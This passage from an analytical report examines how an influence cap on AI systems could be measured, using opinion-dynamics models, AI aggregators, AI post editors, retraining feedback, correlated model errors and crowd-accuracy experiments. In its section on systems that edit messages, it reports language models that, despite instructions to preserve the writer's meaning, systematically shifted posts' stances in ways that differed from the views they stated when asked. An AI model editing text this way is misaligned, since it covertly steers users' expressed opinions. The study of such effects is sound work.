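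In a large population, including the source in the average makes almost no difference, unless the inspector counts each user's copy of the assistant as a separate member. If people have a susceptibility of 0.8 and give the assistant 5% of their attention, counting one copy per person raises the copies' combined share of influence on the average opinion from 17% to 58%. That share would be 50% even if nobody listened to the assistant. A cap is meant to protect what people believe, so the average should include only people.

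An average over people can also hide a group that depends heavily on the source. Suppose a tenth of the population gives half its attention to an assistant and the other half to one another, while everyone else ignores the assistant. With a susceptibility of 0.8, the assistant accounts for 67% of that tenth's average opinion but only 6.7% of the whole population's, so it would pass a 10% cap. Applying the cap to each large group separately would catch this, but it would require defining what counts as a group.

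The time of measurement makes a difference too. In the one-source case, the share after t rounds is the final share times 1 − (a(1 − b))ᵗ. With 5% attention, it grows like this:

| Rounds | a = 0.5 | a = 0.8 | a = 0.9 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 4.6% | 12.4% | 16.9% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 15.6% | 24.6% | 40.1% |
| Final | 4.8% | 16.7% | 31.0% | 100% |

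The last column shows that even the DeGroot model gives a usable number, 40%, if influence is measured after ten rounds. However, nobody knows how long a round lasts. In the student groups, discussions took between 3 and 27 minutes, and the number of rounds the model needed to settle helped predict how long they took. But a regression that also included the order of the dilemmas and the initial spread of opinions explained only 17% of the variation in time. For a whole country, an inspector would have to guess the length of a round.

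A fixed-time share also depends more on the shape of the network. In *Graphical analysis of agent-based opinion formation models*, a simulation study of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, opinions moved less within the same period on a network with a few highly connected hubs than on three other kinds, possibly because they needed longer to spread between its parts. Using final opinions avoids having to choose a time. It is also the cautious choice, because a stubborn source's share of people's average opinion never falls from one round to the next. The drawback is that a system may fail its cap because of influence that would take years to build up.

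### Rules that resist a stubborn agent

Another way out of the trap is to change how people average. In Amir and colleagues' granular DeGroot dynamics, each person rounds the opinions they hear to the nearest step on a fixed scale, takes the average and rounds the result again. If two steps are equally close, they choose the one nearer to their own last opinion. Suppose the steps are whole pounds, and someone at £100 has ten neighbours, nine at £100 and a stubborn one at £104. The average is £100.40, which rounds to £100, so the person stays put. Under the ordinary DeGroot rule, the person would move to £100.40, the first of endless small steps towards £104.

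An earlier version, *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks* (2021), used a tolerance instead of rounding. People keep their previous opinion if it is within a set distance of their neighbours' average. If it is farther away, they move only far enough to come within that distance.

Amir and colleagues prove that under the rounding rule people end up close to the truth with high probability, despite a limited number of stubborn or hostile agents. They assume that nobody, including a stubborn agent, has more than some fixed number of links as the network grows. They also assume that the number of people within r steps of anyone grows slowly with r, as it does on a grid, where six steps reach 168 others if each person has eight neighbours. The proof does not apply to a network where everyone passes a message to ten new people, because six steps then reach more than a million.

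The protection also covers only people beyond a certain distance from the stubborn agent. Finer steps make the crowd more accurate but increase that distance.

Amir and colleagues argue that rounding is realistic because human precision is limited, and they may be right. But a popular assistant exceeds the limit on links and is connected directly to each of its users. Suppose everyone starts at £100 and has twenty neighbours, nineteen people and an assistant that always answers £130. Under whole-pound rounding, everyone moves up by £1 a round and stops at £120, two-thirds of the way to the assistant's figure.

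## Placing an AI system in the network

An inspector has to decide where the AI system sits in the influence matrix before computing its influence share. A chatbot with frozen weights is a stubborn source, so a cap would limit its social power. A system that keeps learning from what people write is closer to an AI aggregator, which has no fixed opinion to count. A writing tool that rewrites people's posts before their friends read them acts as an editor, and it may not appear in the matrix because the friends think they are listening to a person.

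One product can fit all three descriptions. An assistant might answer a question about boilers from frozen weights, edit someone else's post about boilers, and then be trained on both conversations in its next round of training. An inspector may therefore need more than one number to measure its influence.

### An aggregator that learns from its users

In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, the aggregator is one extra node in the DeGroot model. People's opinions enter it through its training weights, which sum to 1. In each round, the aggregator combines its last output with the latest opinions:

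new AI output = r × (last AI output) + (1 − r) × (average of people's opinions, using the training weights)

The persistence r lies between 0 and 1. A system with low persistence follows current opinion closely, as one that retrained every week might, and a system with high persistence changes slowly. At r = 1 it would never change and would be a stubborn source. Each person i gives the AI output a weight bᵢ, their reliance on it, and divides the rest of their attention among people as before:

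new opinion of i = (1 − bᵢ) × (weighted average of the opinions i listens to) + bᵢ × (last AI output)

The aggregator has no starting opinion. Its first output is the training-weighted average of people's starting opinions, produced while people complete one ordinary DeGroot round. If a connected population's opinions would converge without the aggregator, they also converge with it, as long as at least one person relies on it to some degree and nobody relies on it completely.

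The final opinion has an exact formula. Let q be the row of training weights, T the influence matrix among people, and B the table with the reliances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Set the AI node's long-run weight at 1 and write z for the row of people's weights on the same scale. The balance equation then gives

z = (1 − r) q (I − (I − B)T)⁻¹

After the first round, the AI output is qp(0) and people's opinions are Tp(0). Weighting these by 1 and z, and dividing by the total weight, gives

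final opinion = (q + zT) p(0) / (1 + sum of z)

Suppose everyone in a large population listens equally to everyone else and gives the aggregator 10% of their attention. The aggregator's persistence is 0.9. One news outlet in the population supplies half the training weight, and all the other members share the rest equally. The sum of z is then 0.1/0.1 = 1, so the aggregator holds 1/(1 + 1) = 50% of the long-run weight. Whenever everyone has the same reliance b, the aggregator's weight is b/(b + 1 − r), whatever the network. This is the same formula as for the leader with many followers, because the aggregator receives 10% of each person's attention and places 10% of its own weight on the population.

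The aggregator has no starting opinion, so its share of influence is 0%. The 50% of the weight that falls on it passes to the people whose opinions made up its first output, and the outlet gets half of that, or 25%. The other 50% is spread evenly across the whole population, which adds almost nothing to the outlet's share. Without the aggregator, the outlet would have had no more influence than anyone else.

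### Which share the cap should name

A cap on the weight of the system's own starting opinion would be empty, because every aggregator of this kind scores 0%.

Golub and Jackson's theorem concerns the outlet's 25%, which means the crowd's typical error can't fall below a quarter of an individual's. But the 25% comes from the training weights. If the same aggregator learned equally from everyone, its node would still hold 50%, but no starting opinion would hold more than a tiny share. Such an aggregator could even help. In the boiler group, one with the same reliance and persistence that learned equally from A, B and C would cut A's share from 50% to 41.7% and move the final estimate from £102.50 to £104.58, halfway to the plain average.

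The AI node's 50% share of influence matters once the system introduces errors of its own, which the model leaves out. If the developer's tuning adds £10 to the first AI output, everyone's final opinion is £5 higher. A smaller error that recurs eventually does more damage, because an extra 10p at every update raises the population's opinion by 5p a round, without limit.

A cap on an AI aggregator should therefore apply to the AI node's long-run weight, because the system's own errors carry that weight. The cap also limits how much influence a source can gain by supplying training data. In the equal network, the outlet gains the node's weight times the outlet's own weight in the training data, so a 5% cap on the node would limit the gain to 5 percentage points even if the outlet supplied all the data. But the cap is crude because it doesn't distinguish an even-handed aggregator from one that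 mostly repeats a single outlet. An inspector would also want to know the largest share that any other source holds once the AI is in the network.

### How fast the aggregator updates

A developer could lower the node's weight by refreshing the system more often. At 10% reliance, the weight falls from 50% to 10% as persistence drops from 0.9 to 0.1. However, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* warns about fast updating in its main theorem.

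The theorem concerns a majority and a minority, each talking mostly within its own group, which gives the majority more influence than its size warrants. The learning gap is the distance between the final opinion and the plain average of the starting opinions. Nobody knows exactly how segregated a society is or how much each group relies on AI, so a good set of training weights should narrow the gap across a range of segregation and for every combination of reliance. By the theorem, a range of training weights passes this test if persistence is above a certain threshold. Below the threshold, the weights that pass form a set of zero size, so a developer has no realistic chance of choosing one.

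The proof assumes that the range extends to heavy segregation. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, the range must include cases where a link within a group is more than 40 times as likely as a link between groups. The theorem also shows only that reliable improvement is impossible below the threshold, so a fast system may still help in a particular society.

The formula shows how speed can cause harm. Suppose the majority is twice the size of the minority and links within a group are ten times as likely as links between groups. The aggregator learns from each group in proportion to its size. Majority members give it 5% of their attention, and minority members give it 50%. The majority's fair share of influence is 66.7%.

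| | AI node's long-run weight | Majority's share of influence |
|---|---|---|
| No aggregator | none | 77.8% |
| Persistence 0.1 | 10.7% | 83.1% |
| Persistence 0.9 | 52.0% | 75.5% |
| Persistence 0.99 | 91.5% | 68.2% |

The fast aggregator relays current opinion, which already gives the majority too much weight, and the minority listens to this aggregator most. The slow aggregator keeps feeding back its first output, a fair sample of opinion from before the conversation began. A 15% cap on the node's influence would allow the fast system, the only one of the three that makes things worse. But if the slow system's first output were wrong, the result would be disastrous, because the error would carry 91.5% of the weight.

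Changing the training weights doesn't reliably narrow the gap either. When both groups rely on the AI equally, raising the majority's training weight above a certain threshold always widens the gap, and more segregation widens it further. For a majority twice the size of the minority, the threshold is 80%, which is also the influence the majority would have in an almost completely segregated society. Favoring the minority in training helps only at moderate levels of segregation, and this result holds only when reliance on the AI is low. It overcorrects when there is little segregation, and when there is a lot, the groups talk too little to keep the aggregator in check.

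### One aggregator or several

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* also compares a single global aggregator with local ones, such as a newspaper or a specialised model. In its model there are two topics, and each group has first-hand information about only one of them. Each local aggregator covers one topic and learns only from the group that knows about it, and that group relies on it more than outsiders do. With local aggregators, the final opinion on both topics is closer to the truth than it would be with no aggregator. Replacing them with a global aggregator that uses the same training weights for both topics moves the final opinion on at least one topic further from the truth.

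This is because people with no information start at zero, so the informed group's share of influence determines how close the final opinion gets to the truth. With a global aggregator, the two groups' shares are the same on both topics and sum to 100%, so raising one group's share improves opinions on its topic and worsens them on the other. In the population from the table, opinions without an aggregator get 78% of the way to the truth on the majority's topic and 22% on the minority's. With two local aggregators that have a persistence of 0.9 and a reliance of 10% among the informed group and 5% outside it, those figures would be 91% and 62%.

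This advantage depends heavily on treating ignorance as a firm opinion of zero. In the model of Banerjee and colleagues, the average leaves out people who have no opinion, so much of the advantage would presumably disappear. The result is still a problem for a cap, because each of these helpful local aggregators holds more than 40% of the long-run weight on its own topic.

### Systems that edit messages

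An AI system that edits people's posts changes what they hear from one another. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine language models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and atheism. They instructed the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. Text classifiers scored each post before and after editing, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

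The edits systematically shifted the opinions expressed in the posts. When one of the Gemma models improved Twitter posts on six topics, it moved them towards "in favour" on five and towards "against" on atheism, all by statistically significant amounts. The other models behaved similarly, with a few exceptions. The main analysis left out any edit that reversed the writer's stance, so a user might well accept these changes without noticing. An inspector could not have predicted the shifts reliably by asking the models for their views, because the opinions they expressed correlated only moderately with their edits (r = 0.41). For example, the models expressed a favourable opinion of atheism when asked directly but still tended to edit posts against it.

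Tsirtsis and colleagues then add an editor to the Friedkin–Johnsen model, so that everyone hears edited versions of their neighbours' opinions. In the simplest case, the editor moves every opinion a fixed fraction of the way towards one neutral point. The editor then acts as an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion never changes. If everyone has the same susceptibility and receives as much attention as they give, the neutral point's share of the average opinion follows the one-source formula, with that fraction in place of direct attention. At a susceptibility of 0.9, moving each opinion 5% of the way would give the neutral point a 31% share.

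Real edits are less regular, so they also simulated the effect of the edits they had measured, using a Twitter network of about 80,000 users. On abortion, opinion leaned against at the start and stayed there without AI, but moved towards "in favour" as more users adopted the editor. With 60% of users adopting it, the final shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the average change the edits made to people's starting opinions. The largest shifts came when opinion was almost evenly split and the editor favoured the smaller side. The starting opinions and susceptibilities were invented, so the 8.9 figure shows how far an editor's effect could grow in this model and isn't an estimate for Twitter.

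A matrix of who listens to whom would show no attention going to the AI editor. In the simplest case, the editor acts like an invisible neighbour with a single opinion, so an inspector could add it to the matrix and cap its share. But an editor that made every post more emphatic, whichever way the post leaned, would have no single opinion to add, and so no share to cap.

Limiting the size of each edit would still work. Suppose no edit moves an opinion by more than d, and nobody's susceptibility is above a. In each round, the gap between a person's opinion and what it would have been without the editor is at most a × (the largest gap in the previous round + d). The gap therefore never exceeds d × a/(1 − a). If edits move opinions by at most 1 point on a 100-point scale, the editor shifts nobody's opinion by more than 4 points when the highest susceptibility is 0.8, or 9 points when it is 0.9.

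The developer of the underlying model may not control the size or direction of the edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues also audited X's "Explain this post" feature, in which the chatbot Grok adds context to users' posts. They ran X's published prompt on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the post and 4% opposed it. When they removed one of the prompt's four guidelines, which asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives", the bias was no longer statistically significant. The audit is small, and another language model classified the claims, but it suggests that an inspector would have to test each feature as deployed and retest it whenever the prompt changed.

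### When errors feed back into training

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, ask when errors that circulate between people and a retrained AI die out, and when they grow. Near the truth, their model reduces to two equations:

next social error = m × (social error) + k × (AI error)

next AI error = g × (AI error) + (1 − g) × (social error)

Here m is how much of society's error survives a round of conversation, k is how much of the AI's error gets into society, and g is how much of the AI's last state carries over when it retrains. Errors die out if m + k is below 1 and grow without limit if it is above 1. The value of g affects how quickly errors die out or grow, but not which of these happens.

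Suppose people get 20% of their information from AI, resharing multiplies errors by 1.2, and checking removes 10% of them each round. Then m = 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.864 and k = 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The sum is 1.044, so errors grow. If the AI's error stayed constant instead of depending on society's, social error would level off, because m alone is below 1. Filtering out just over 24% of the AI's error before it reached people would also stop the growth.

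Without the AI, the same numbers give 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so errors would grow even faster. In these equations, an AI can't destabilise a society whose own conversations already shrink errors, because it adds no amplification. Limiting people's attention to the AI would make this example worse, since halving their reliance on it raises the sum from 1.044 to 1.062. The model therefore supports filtering AI output more than it supports an influence cap. It also covers only small errors, so its prediction that they grow without limit shouldn't be taken literally.

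Feedback can also change opinions when the AI makes no errors. *How predictions drive consensus* (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, 2026) models a platform that predicts people's opinions, influences those opinions through its predictions, and then trains on the results. In the model, even perfectly accurate predictions pull opinions together, and they sometimes produce consensus where peer influence alone would leave lasting disagreement. The platform does this partly by linking strangers, as when one shopper's purchase affects what another sees. A map of who talks to whom would miss those links, so influence shares computed from it would be wrong.

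### What counts as one source

Overlap between AI systems' errors weakens a cap, as overlap between people's errors does. Suppose four equally accurate AI systems each hold 5% of influence. If their errors are independent, together they add as much error as one such system with a share of 10%. If their errors are identical, the shares simply add up to 20%. In between, n systems with a share of s each and an error correlation of ρ do the damage of a single source with a share of

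s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

With a correlation of 0.6, four systems that each have 5% of the influence are equivalent to one with about 16.7%. An inspector who checked them one by one against a 10% cap would pass all four.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 71 models made the same mistakes on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. On the first set, having the same developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points. One Google model and one Writer model gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although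 Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Newer models show the same pattern. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems on 32 difficult patient cases. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, a majority of the systems chose the same wrong option, and six of the seven recommended the same operation for a patient who needed conservative care. These were edge cases, on which such systems often fail, so their errors may overlap less on everyday medical questions.

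The formula needs a correlation, and three studies report one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used language models as judges of other models' answers. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different providers and at 0.40 among Google's Gemini models, so using models from different companies did not make the errors more independent. Between leading models and open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download, the correlation was only 0.07. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six laboratories on 41 questions and found a correlation of 0.43 under one grading method and 0.21 under another.

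The highest figure comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), in which GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events that had already been decided. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. That probably overstates the overlap, because the error is the distance from an outcome of 0 or 1, so when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points. A correlation doesn't measure a bias that systems share, and shared biases add up without cancelling. Four systems that each have 5% of the influence and are all 10 points too high would raise the average opinion by 2 points.

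| Errors compared | Correlation | Four systems at 5% each are equivalent to one at |
|---|---|---|
| Independent systems | 0 | 10.0% |
| Leading and open-weight judges, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.07 | 11.0% |
| Six laboratories, second grading, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* | 0.21 | 12.8% |
| Leading judges from different providers, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.42 | 15.0% |
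| Six laboratories, first grading, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* | 0.43 | 15.1% |
| Forecasts, Spiro | 0.77 | 18.2% |
| Identical systems | 1 | 20.0% |

The correlation depends on the task and the grading, so an inspector would have to measure it on the kinds of questions the cap is meant to protect. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) offers an easier first screen. It measures how well a compression program can exploit patterns shared by two models' ordinary replies. Among 38 models, the pairs with the least shared structure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs with the most. The method needs only the models' outputs, but it ranks pairs by likely overlap and doesn't give a correlation for the formula.

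Shared errors do harm only if people adopt them. Spiro tested whether forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus moved towards the models' answers after ChatGPT appeared, and found no evidence of this beyond a general movement towards the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also far more accurate than the models, so they have less reason than most people to defer to the models.

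The most defensible definition of one source for a cap starts from the underlying model. All copies of a model count as one source and their shares add up, whatever brand they carry, so a developer would gain nothing by splitting a product into several brands. Copies vary a little in their answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. On average, 89% of the answers to a question were the same, yet the most common answer was right only 48% of the time. Most of a model's mistakes would therefore reach all its users in the same form. The formula would count different models together according to their measured correlation.

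This definition leaves open who has to act when a group of systems breaks the cap together. Four systems with a correlation of 0.6 could each hold only about 1.5% if their combined effect is to stay within 5%. A developer could meet that limit and the group could still exceed the cap because a rival grew, or because the rival's next model began to make the same mistakes as the developer's.

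## Checking that less concentration would help: experiments on crowd accuracy

A cap on influence is worth having only for questions where spreading influence more evenly would make people's beliefs more accurate. The theorem behind the cap assumes that starting opinions are independent, right on average and limited in range. Real guesses often break the last two conditions, and experiments with groups show how much this matters.

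### Influence that narrows a group without correcting it

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, recruited 144 students at ETH Zürich for 12 sessions of 12 people. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and estimated six quantities, such as the length of the Swiss–Italian border, five times each. On two questions per session, students learned nothing about one another's answers. On two others they saw the group's average between rounds, and on the other two they saw everybody's earlier estimates. Students earned money for coming within 40% of the truth, and more for coming within 20% or 10%, but nothing for agreeing with others.

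Seeing other people's answers sharply reduced the spread of estimates but did not significantly reduce the group's error. The true value also moved towards the edge of the range of answers, which would have made the group less useful to an official consulting it. The students became more confident but not more accurate.

The errors in the students' starting estimates were very different from those the theorem assumes. Many students got the order of magnitude wrong, and a few very high guesses pulled the arithmetic mean far above the true value.

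| Question | True value | Plain average | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population density of Switzerland | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
| Length of the Swiss–Italian border | 734 | 1,959 | 338 | 300 |
| New immigrants to Zurich | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 | 10,000 |
| Murders in Switzerland, 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |
| Rapes in Switzerland, 2006 | 639 | 1,017 | 285 | 250 |
| Assaults in Switzerland, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 | 4,000 |

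The plain average was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate only 21.3% of the time. Lorenz and colleagues measured the group's error using the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates. On the logarithmic scale, the geometric mean was closer than an individual's first estimate 77.1% of the time.

That error did fall slightly when students saw the group's average. The average was too high on all six questions and the typical student's estimate was too low, so seeing the average pulled students in the right direction. An inaccurate source can therefore make a crowd more accurate if its error is in the opposite direction from the crowd's.

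### Equal networks, hubs and networks that change

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that social influence made group estimates more accurate in decentralised networks, where participants influenced one another as equals, and less accurate in centralised ones. In their online experiment, people estimated quantities such as the calorie content of food, both before and after seeing others' estimates. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a decentralised network, a centralised one or a control group, and to positions within the networks.

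The students in Zurich were also equally connected, since each of them saw the same information, so the pattern of connections can't explain why only one experiment found a clear gain. Part of the difference may come from who changes their mind. Even when everybody receives equal attention, people who revise their estimates less end up with more influence. Tian and colleagues note that in Becker's experiment, as in several others, those people tended to be more accurate.

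Suppose four people estimate the cost of a boiler repair, two with a typical error of £10 and two with a typical error of £30. With equal influence, the group's typical error is £11.20. Now suppose each accurate person gives 20% of their weight to the others and each inaccurate person gives 40%, split evenly in both cases. In the DeGroot model, each accurate person then has twice the influence of each inaccurate one, and the group's typical error falls to £8.50. If the accurate people give 40% and the inaccurate people give 20%, it rises to £14.30.

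This mechanism depends on accurate people knowing that they should hold out, which they often don't know. Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, asked 52 people 32 general-knowledge questions and found almost no correlation between confidence and error (−0.03). Only the highest of six confidence ratings was a useful guide to accuracy, with about 80% of those answers good or very good. In a second experiment, 59 people saw another participant's estimate and confidence level, and most kept their own answer if they were more confident. When Moussaïd and colleagues simulated larger groups from these results, a single highly confident person could draw the group towards their view. An assistant that states everything in the same assured tone might gain influence in this way whether or not it was accurate, though these experiments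 involved only people.

In *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds*, Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2020) studied groups whose members received feedback on performance and could change whom they followed. These groups' estimates were more accurate than those of their best-performing member. Members shifted their attention towards accurate peers, who were also harder to sway.

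These groups improved by concentrating their influence, and a cap would have stopped the improvement as soon as an accurate source reached the limit. But they needed feedback to improve, and without it people would have had no good way to tell whom to follow.

### How a random centre can beat the average

In the review *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, Centola (2022) calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) argue in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* that the effect of centralisation depends on how the initial estimates are distributed and can reverse.

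Their model has a centralisation parameter ω between 0 and 1:

group's estimate = ω × (central person's starting estimate) + (1 − ω) × (plain average of all starting estimates)

At ω = 0 everyone has equal influence, and at ω = 1 the central person decides alone. In a group of n people, the centre's influence share is ω + (1 − ω)/n. If the centre of a star-shaped network listens equally to everyone, and everyone else divides their attention equally between the centre and themselves, ω approaches one-third as the group grows. Almaatouq and colleagues use this value in their main simulations. They choose the central person at random and ask how often the centralised estimate is closer to the truth than the plain average.

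Suppose a boiler repair costs £100. Nine people guess £90 and a tenth, who has misplaced a digit, guesses £1,000. The plain average is £181. There is a 90% chance that the centre is one of the nine. In that case, with ω at one-third, the centralised group's estimate is £150.70, which is closer to the true cost.

The tenth time, the person at the centre is the one who guessed £1,000, and the group's estimate is £454. Whether centralisation helped overall depends on how one scores the errors.

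| | Plain average | Random centre, ω = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being the closer of the two | 10% | 90% |
| Average size of error | £81 | £81 |
| Typical error (root mean square) | £81 | £122 |

The tie in the middle row follows from a general rule. The centralised estimate, averaged over everyone who might be at the centre, equals the plain average. If the penalty for an error rises at least in proportion to its size, as it does for absolute and squared errors, a random centre can never beat the plain average in expectation. It can only be closer to the truth more often, while occasionally being very wrong. Someone who wants to be roughly right on most questions may accept that trade-off, but a regulator worried about a whole population being badly wrong probably wouldn't.

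### When the starting estimates favour concentration

The guess of £1,000 represents a heavy tail, in which extreme values are rare but large enough to dominate an average. Almaatouq and colleagues show in an earlier version with fuller proofs, *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (2020), that if the tail is so heavy that the distribution has no finite mean, a random centre almost always does better than the average in a large enough crowd. When the average is far too high, one enormous guess is usually the cause, and a random centre is unlikely to be the person who made it.

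The guarantee is much weaker for log-normal estimates, whose logarithms follow a bell curve. The proof gives the random centre about an even chance, and only if the standard deviation of the logarithms exceeds √(ln n / 2), where n is the number of people. To meet this condition, typical errors must exceed a factor of about 4 in a group of 50 people and about 14 in a group of a million. Although the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, it gives little reason to expect dispersion alone to favour concentration in a national population.

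The effect of a centre also depends on the crowd's bias. In a large crowd with log-normal estimates, the plain average is close to the distribution's mean, which high guesses pull above the median. A random centre with ω at one-third typically moves the group's estimate a third of the way from the mean down towards the median. This helps if people tend to overestimate, because the truth then lies below both, but it hurts if they underestimate so badly that the truth lies above the mean.

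The truth fell between the median and the mean on all six Swiss questions, a case in which theory predicts no clear winner. Taking the figures in the table at face value, moving the estimate one-third of the way from the mean to the median would have brought it closer to the truth every time. On population density, this step would have reduced the estimate from 2,644 to about 1,806, still almost ten times the true value, while the median was 54 away from the truth. The median was closer to the truth than the centralised estimate on five of the six questions.

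So heavy tails are a better argument against plain averaging than for giving somebody a large share of influence. Real people may not use plain averages anyway. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, model each revised estimate as a weighted average of logarithms. Log-normal guesses have thin tails on that scale, so the usual case for dispersed influence applies again. *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* models people who move towards common opinions instead of the average, and a wild guess would have little effect on them either.

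### The reanalysis of 99 groups

Almaatouq and colleagues tested their theory on data from four published experiments, including those of Lorenz and Becker. The data covered 15,562 individual estimates by 2,885 people in 99 groups on 54 tasks. For each task, they calculated R, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well a log-normal curve fits the starting estimates compared with a normal curve. At 0.5 the two fit equally well, and higher values indicate a heavier tail. R was above 0.5 for most tasks.

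Below 0.5, groups made larger errors if their members exchanged estimates than if they didn't. Above 0.5, they made smaller ones. The interaction was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The coefficients in the earlier version, which differ slightly from the published ones, give a sense of the size of the effect:

| R | Chance that a group improves after exchanging estimates | Change in error compared with groups that did not exchange estimates |
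|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 32% | 0.53 standard deviations larger |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.04 larger |
| 0.6 | 59% | 0.46 smaller |
| 0.7 | 71% | 0.96 smaller |

The reversal is striking, but the reanalysis compared 582 results from groups that interacted with 105 from groups that did not, rather than comparing networks with large and small hubs. It rested on the premise that any interaction makes influence less equal, so Becker's decentralised networks counted as centralised. The data show when interaction helps, but they do not establish when a dominant source helps.

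A random centre can't reduce the average absolute error, yet that error fell in the interacting groups, so something else probably contributed. Perhaps accurate people changed their estimates less, or participants gave less weight to extreme guesses.

The result for error size also depends on how the tail is measured. The statistical interaction disappeared when Almaatouq and colleagues replaced R with skewness or kurtosis, two standard measures of a distribution's shape, but remained when they used the Hill estimate, which measures the tail directly. All three alternatives still predicted whether a group would improve after interacting.

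### Why an AI system is not a randomly chosen person

The randomly chosen centre wins most of the time because wild guessers are rare and seldom hold that position. An AI system differs because the same model is at the centre for every question, with whatever strengths and blind spots it has.

This could work in the system's favour. In the boiler example, an assistant that always answered £90 would bring the group's estimate to £150.70 every time, with no risk of £454. A model that is roughly right about prices might be a much better centre than a random person. An assistant that had learned the wrong figure would reliably make the estimate worse. Almaatouq and colleagues expect that if accuracy and position are correlated, positively or negatively, the effects of centralisation will become larger and more consistent across tasks.

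Each group in the experiments had its own members, so one group's dominant person had no influence on the other groups. Suppose 100 towns each have a different random centre with ω at one-third. The centres' errors largely cancel across towns, so they add an error only about 3% as large as an individual's to the national average. If all 100 towns have the same centre, the added error is about 33% as large as an individual's. Experiments on separate small groups can't detect this loss, because accuracy is measured within each group.

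### When everyone receives the same advice

The closest these experiments come to shared AI advice is the condition in which all 12 of Lorenz's students saw the same average. Diversity fell and accuracy barely moved, and an experiment needs to report the two separately because one can change without the other. Lorenz and colleagues use an identity that connects them:

(group's error)² = average of (each person's error)² − average of (each person's distance from the group's average)²

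The last term is the group's diversity. Suppose the repair costs £100 and four people guess £70, £90, £110 and £150. Their average is £105. An assistant then tells all four that the cost is £110, and each moves their guess halfway towards that figure, to £90, £100, £110 and £130.

| | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error of the individuals | 900 | 275 |
| Diversity | 875 | 218.75 |
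| Squared error of the group's average | 25 | 56.25 |
| Error of the group's average | £5 | £7.50 |

Three people's estimates improved and nobody's got worse, yet the average of the four moved away from the truth. The assistant would therefore look like a success in a study that measured only individual accuracy and a failure in one that measured only the group's average. The right measure depends on how the estimates are used. Individual accuracy matters to someone paying for their own boiler, while the group's average matters where a poll, a vote or a market combines many people's judgements.

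People may also follow a single estimate more readily than several conflicting ones. Jayles and colleagues asked 216 people, in 18 groups of 12, to answer 42 estimation questions. After answering alone, participants saw between 1 and 11 other people's estimates, either separately or as one geometric mean, and then answered again. They gave the mean more weight than the separate estimates, and more still when it summarised more estimates. Accuracy nevertheless improved by a similar amount whether they saw the mean or the separate estimates.

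If an assistant's single answer has the same effect, the direct attention it receives will depend partly on its format. An experiment could test this by giving some groups one shared answer, others several differing answers from the same model, and others no advice. It should include questions that the model gets wrong, because those are the questions on which shared advice does harm.

### A test to apply before setting a cap

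Someone setting a cap can begin by collecting estimates from people who have not yet consulted the system or one another. If the mean and median are close, the tail is probably thin and dispersed influence should reduce random error. If the mean is several times the median, as in Zurich, a calculation based on plain averaging is unreliable and the test needs to be repeated on a logarithmic scale. Almaatouq and colleagues point out that similar questions tend to produce similar distributions, so past questions can serve as a guide. Probabilities can't have heavy tails because they stay between 0 and 1, so the exception Almaatouq and colleagues describe applies mainly to open-ended quantities such as prices, numbers of victims and distances.

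Checking for shared bias requires past questions with known answers. Suppose people underestimate repair costs by £15 on average, with a standard deviation of £30. One unbiased source has a 10% influence share, and everyone else's share is tiny. The group's typical error is then about £13.80. Lowering the source's share to 1% raises the error to about £14.90, because the source was correcting a little of the bias. If the source shares the £15 bias, the same cut only reduces the error from £15.30 to £15. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how influence among biased people bunches their estimates more tightly around the wrong answer, which gives a false sense of agreement.

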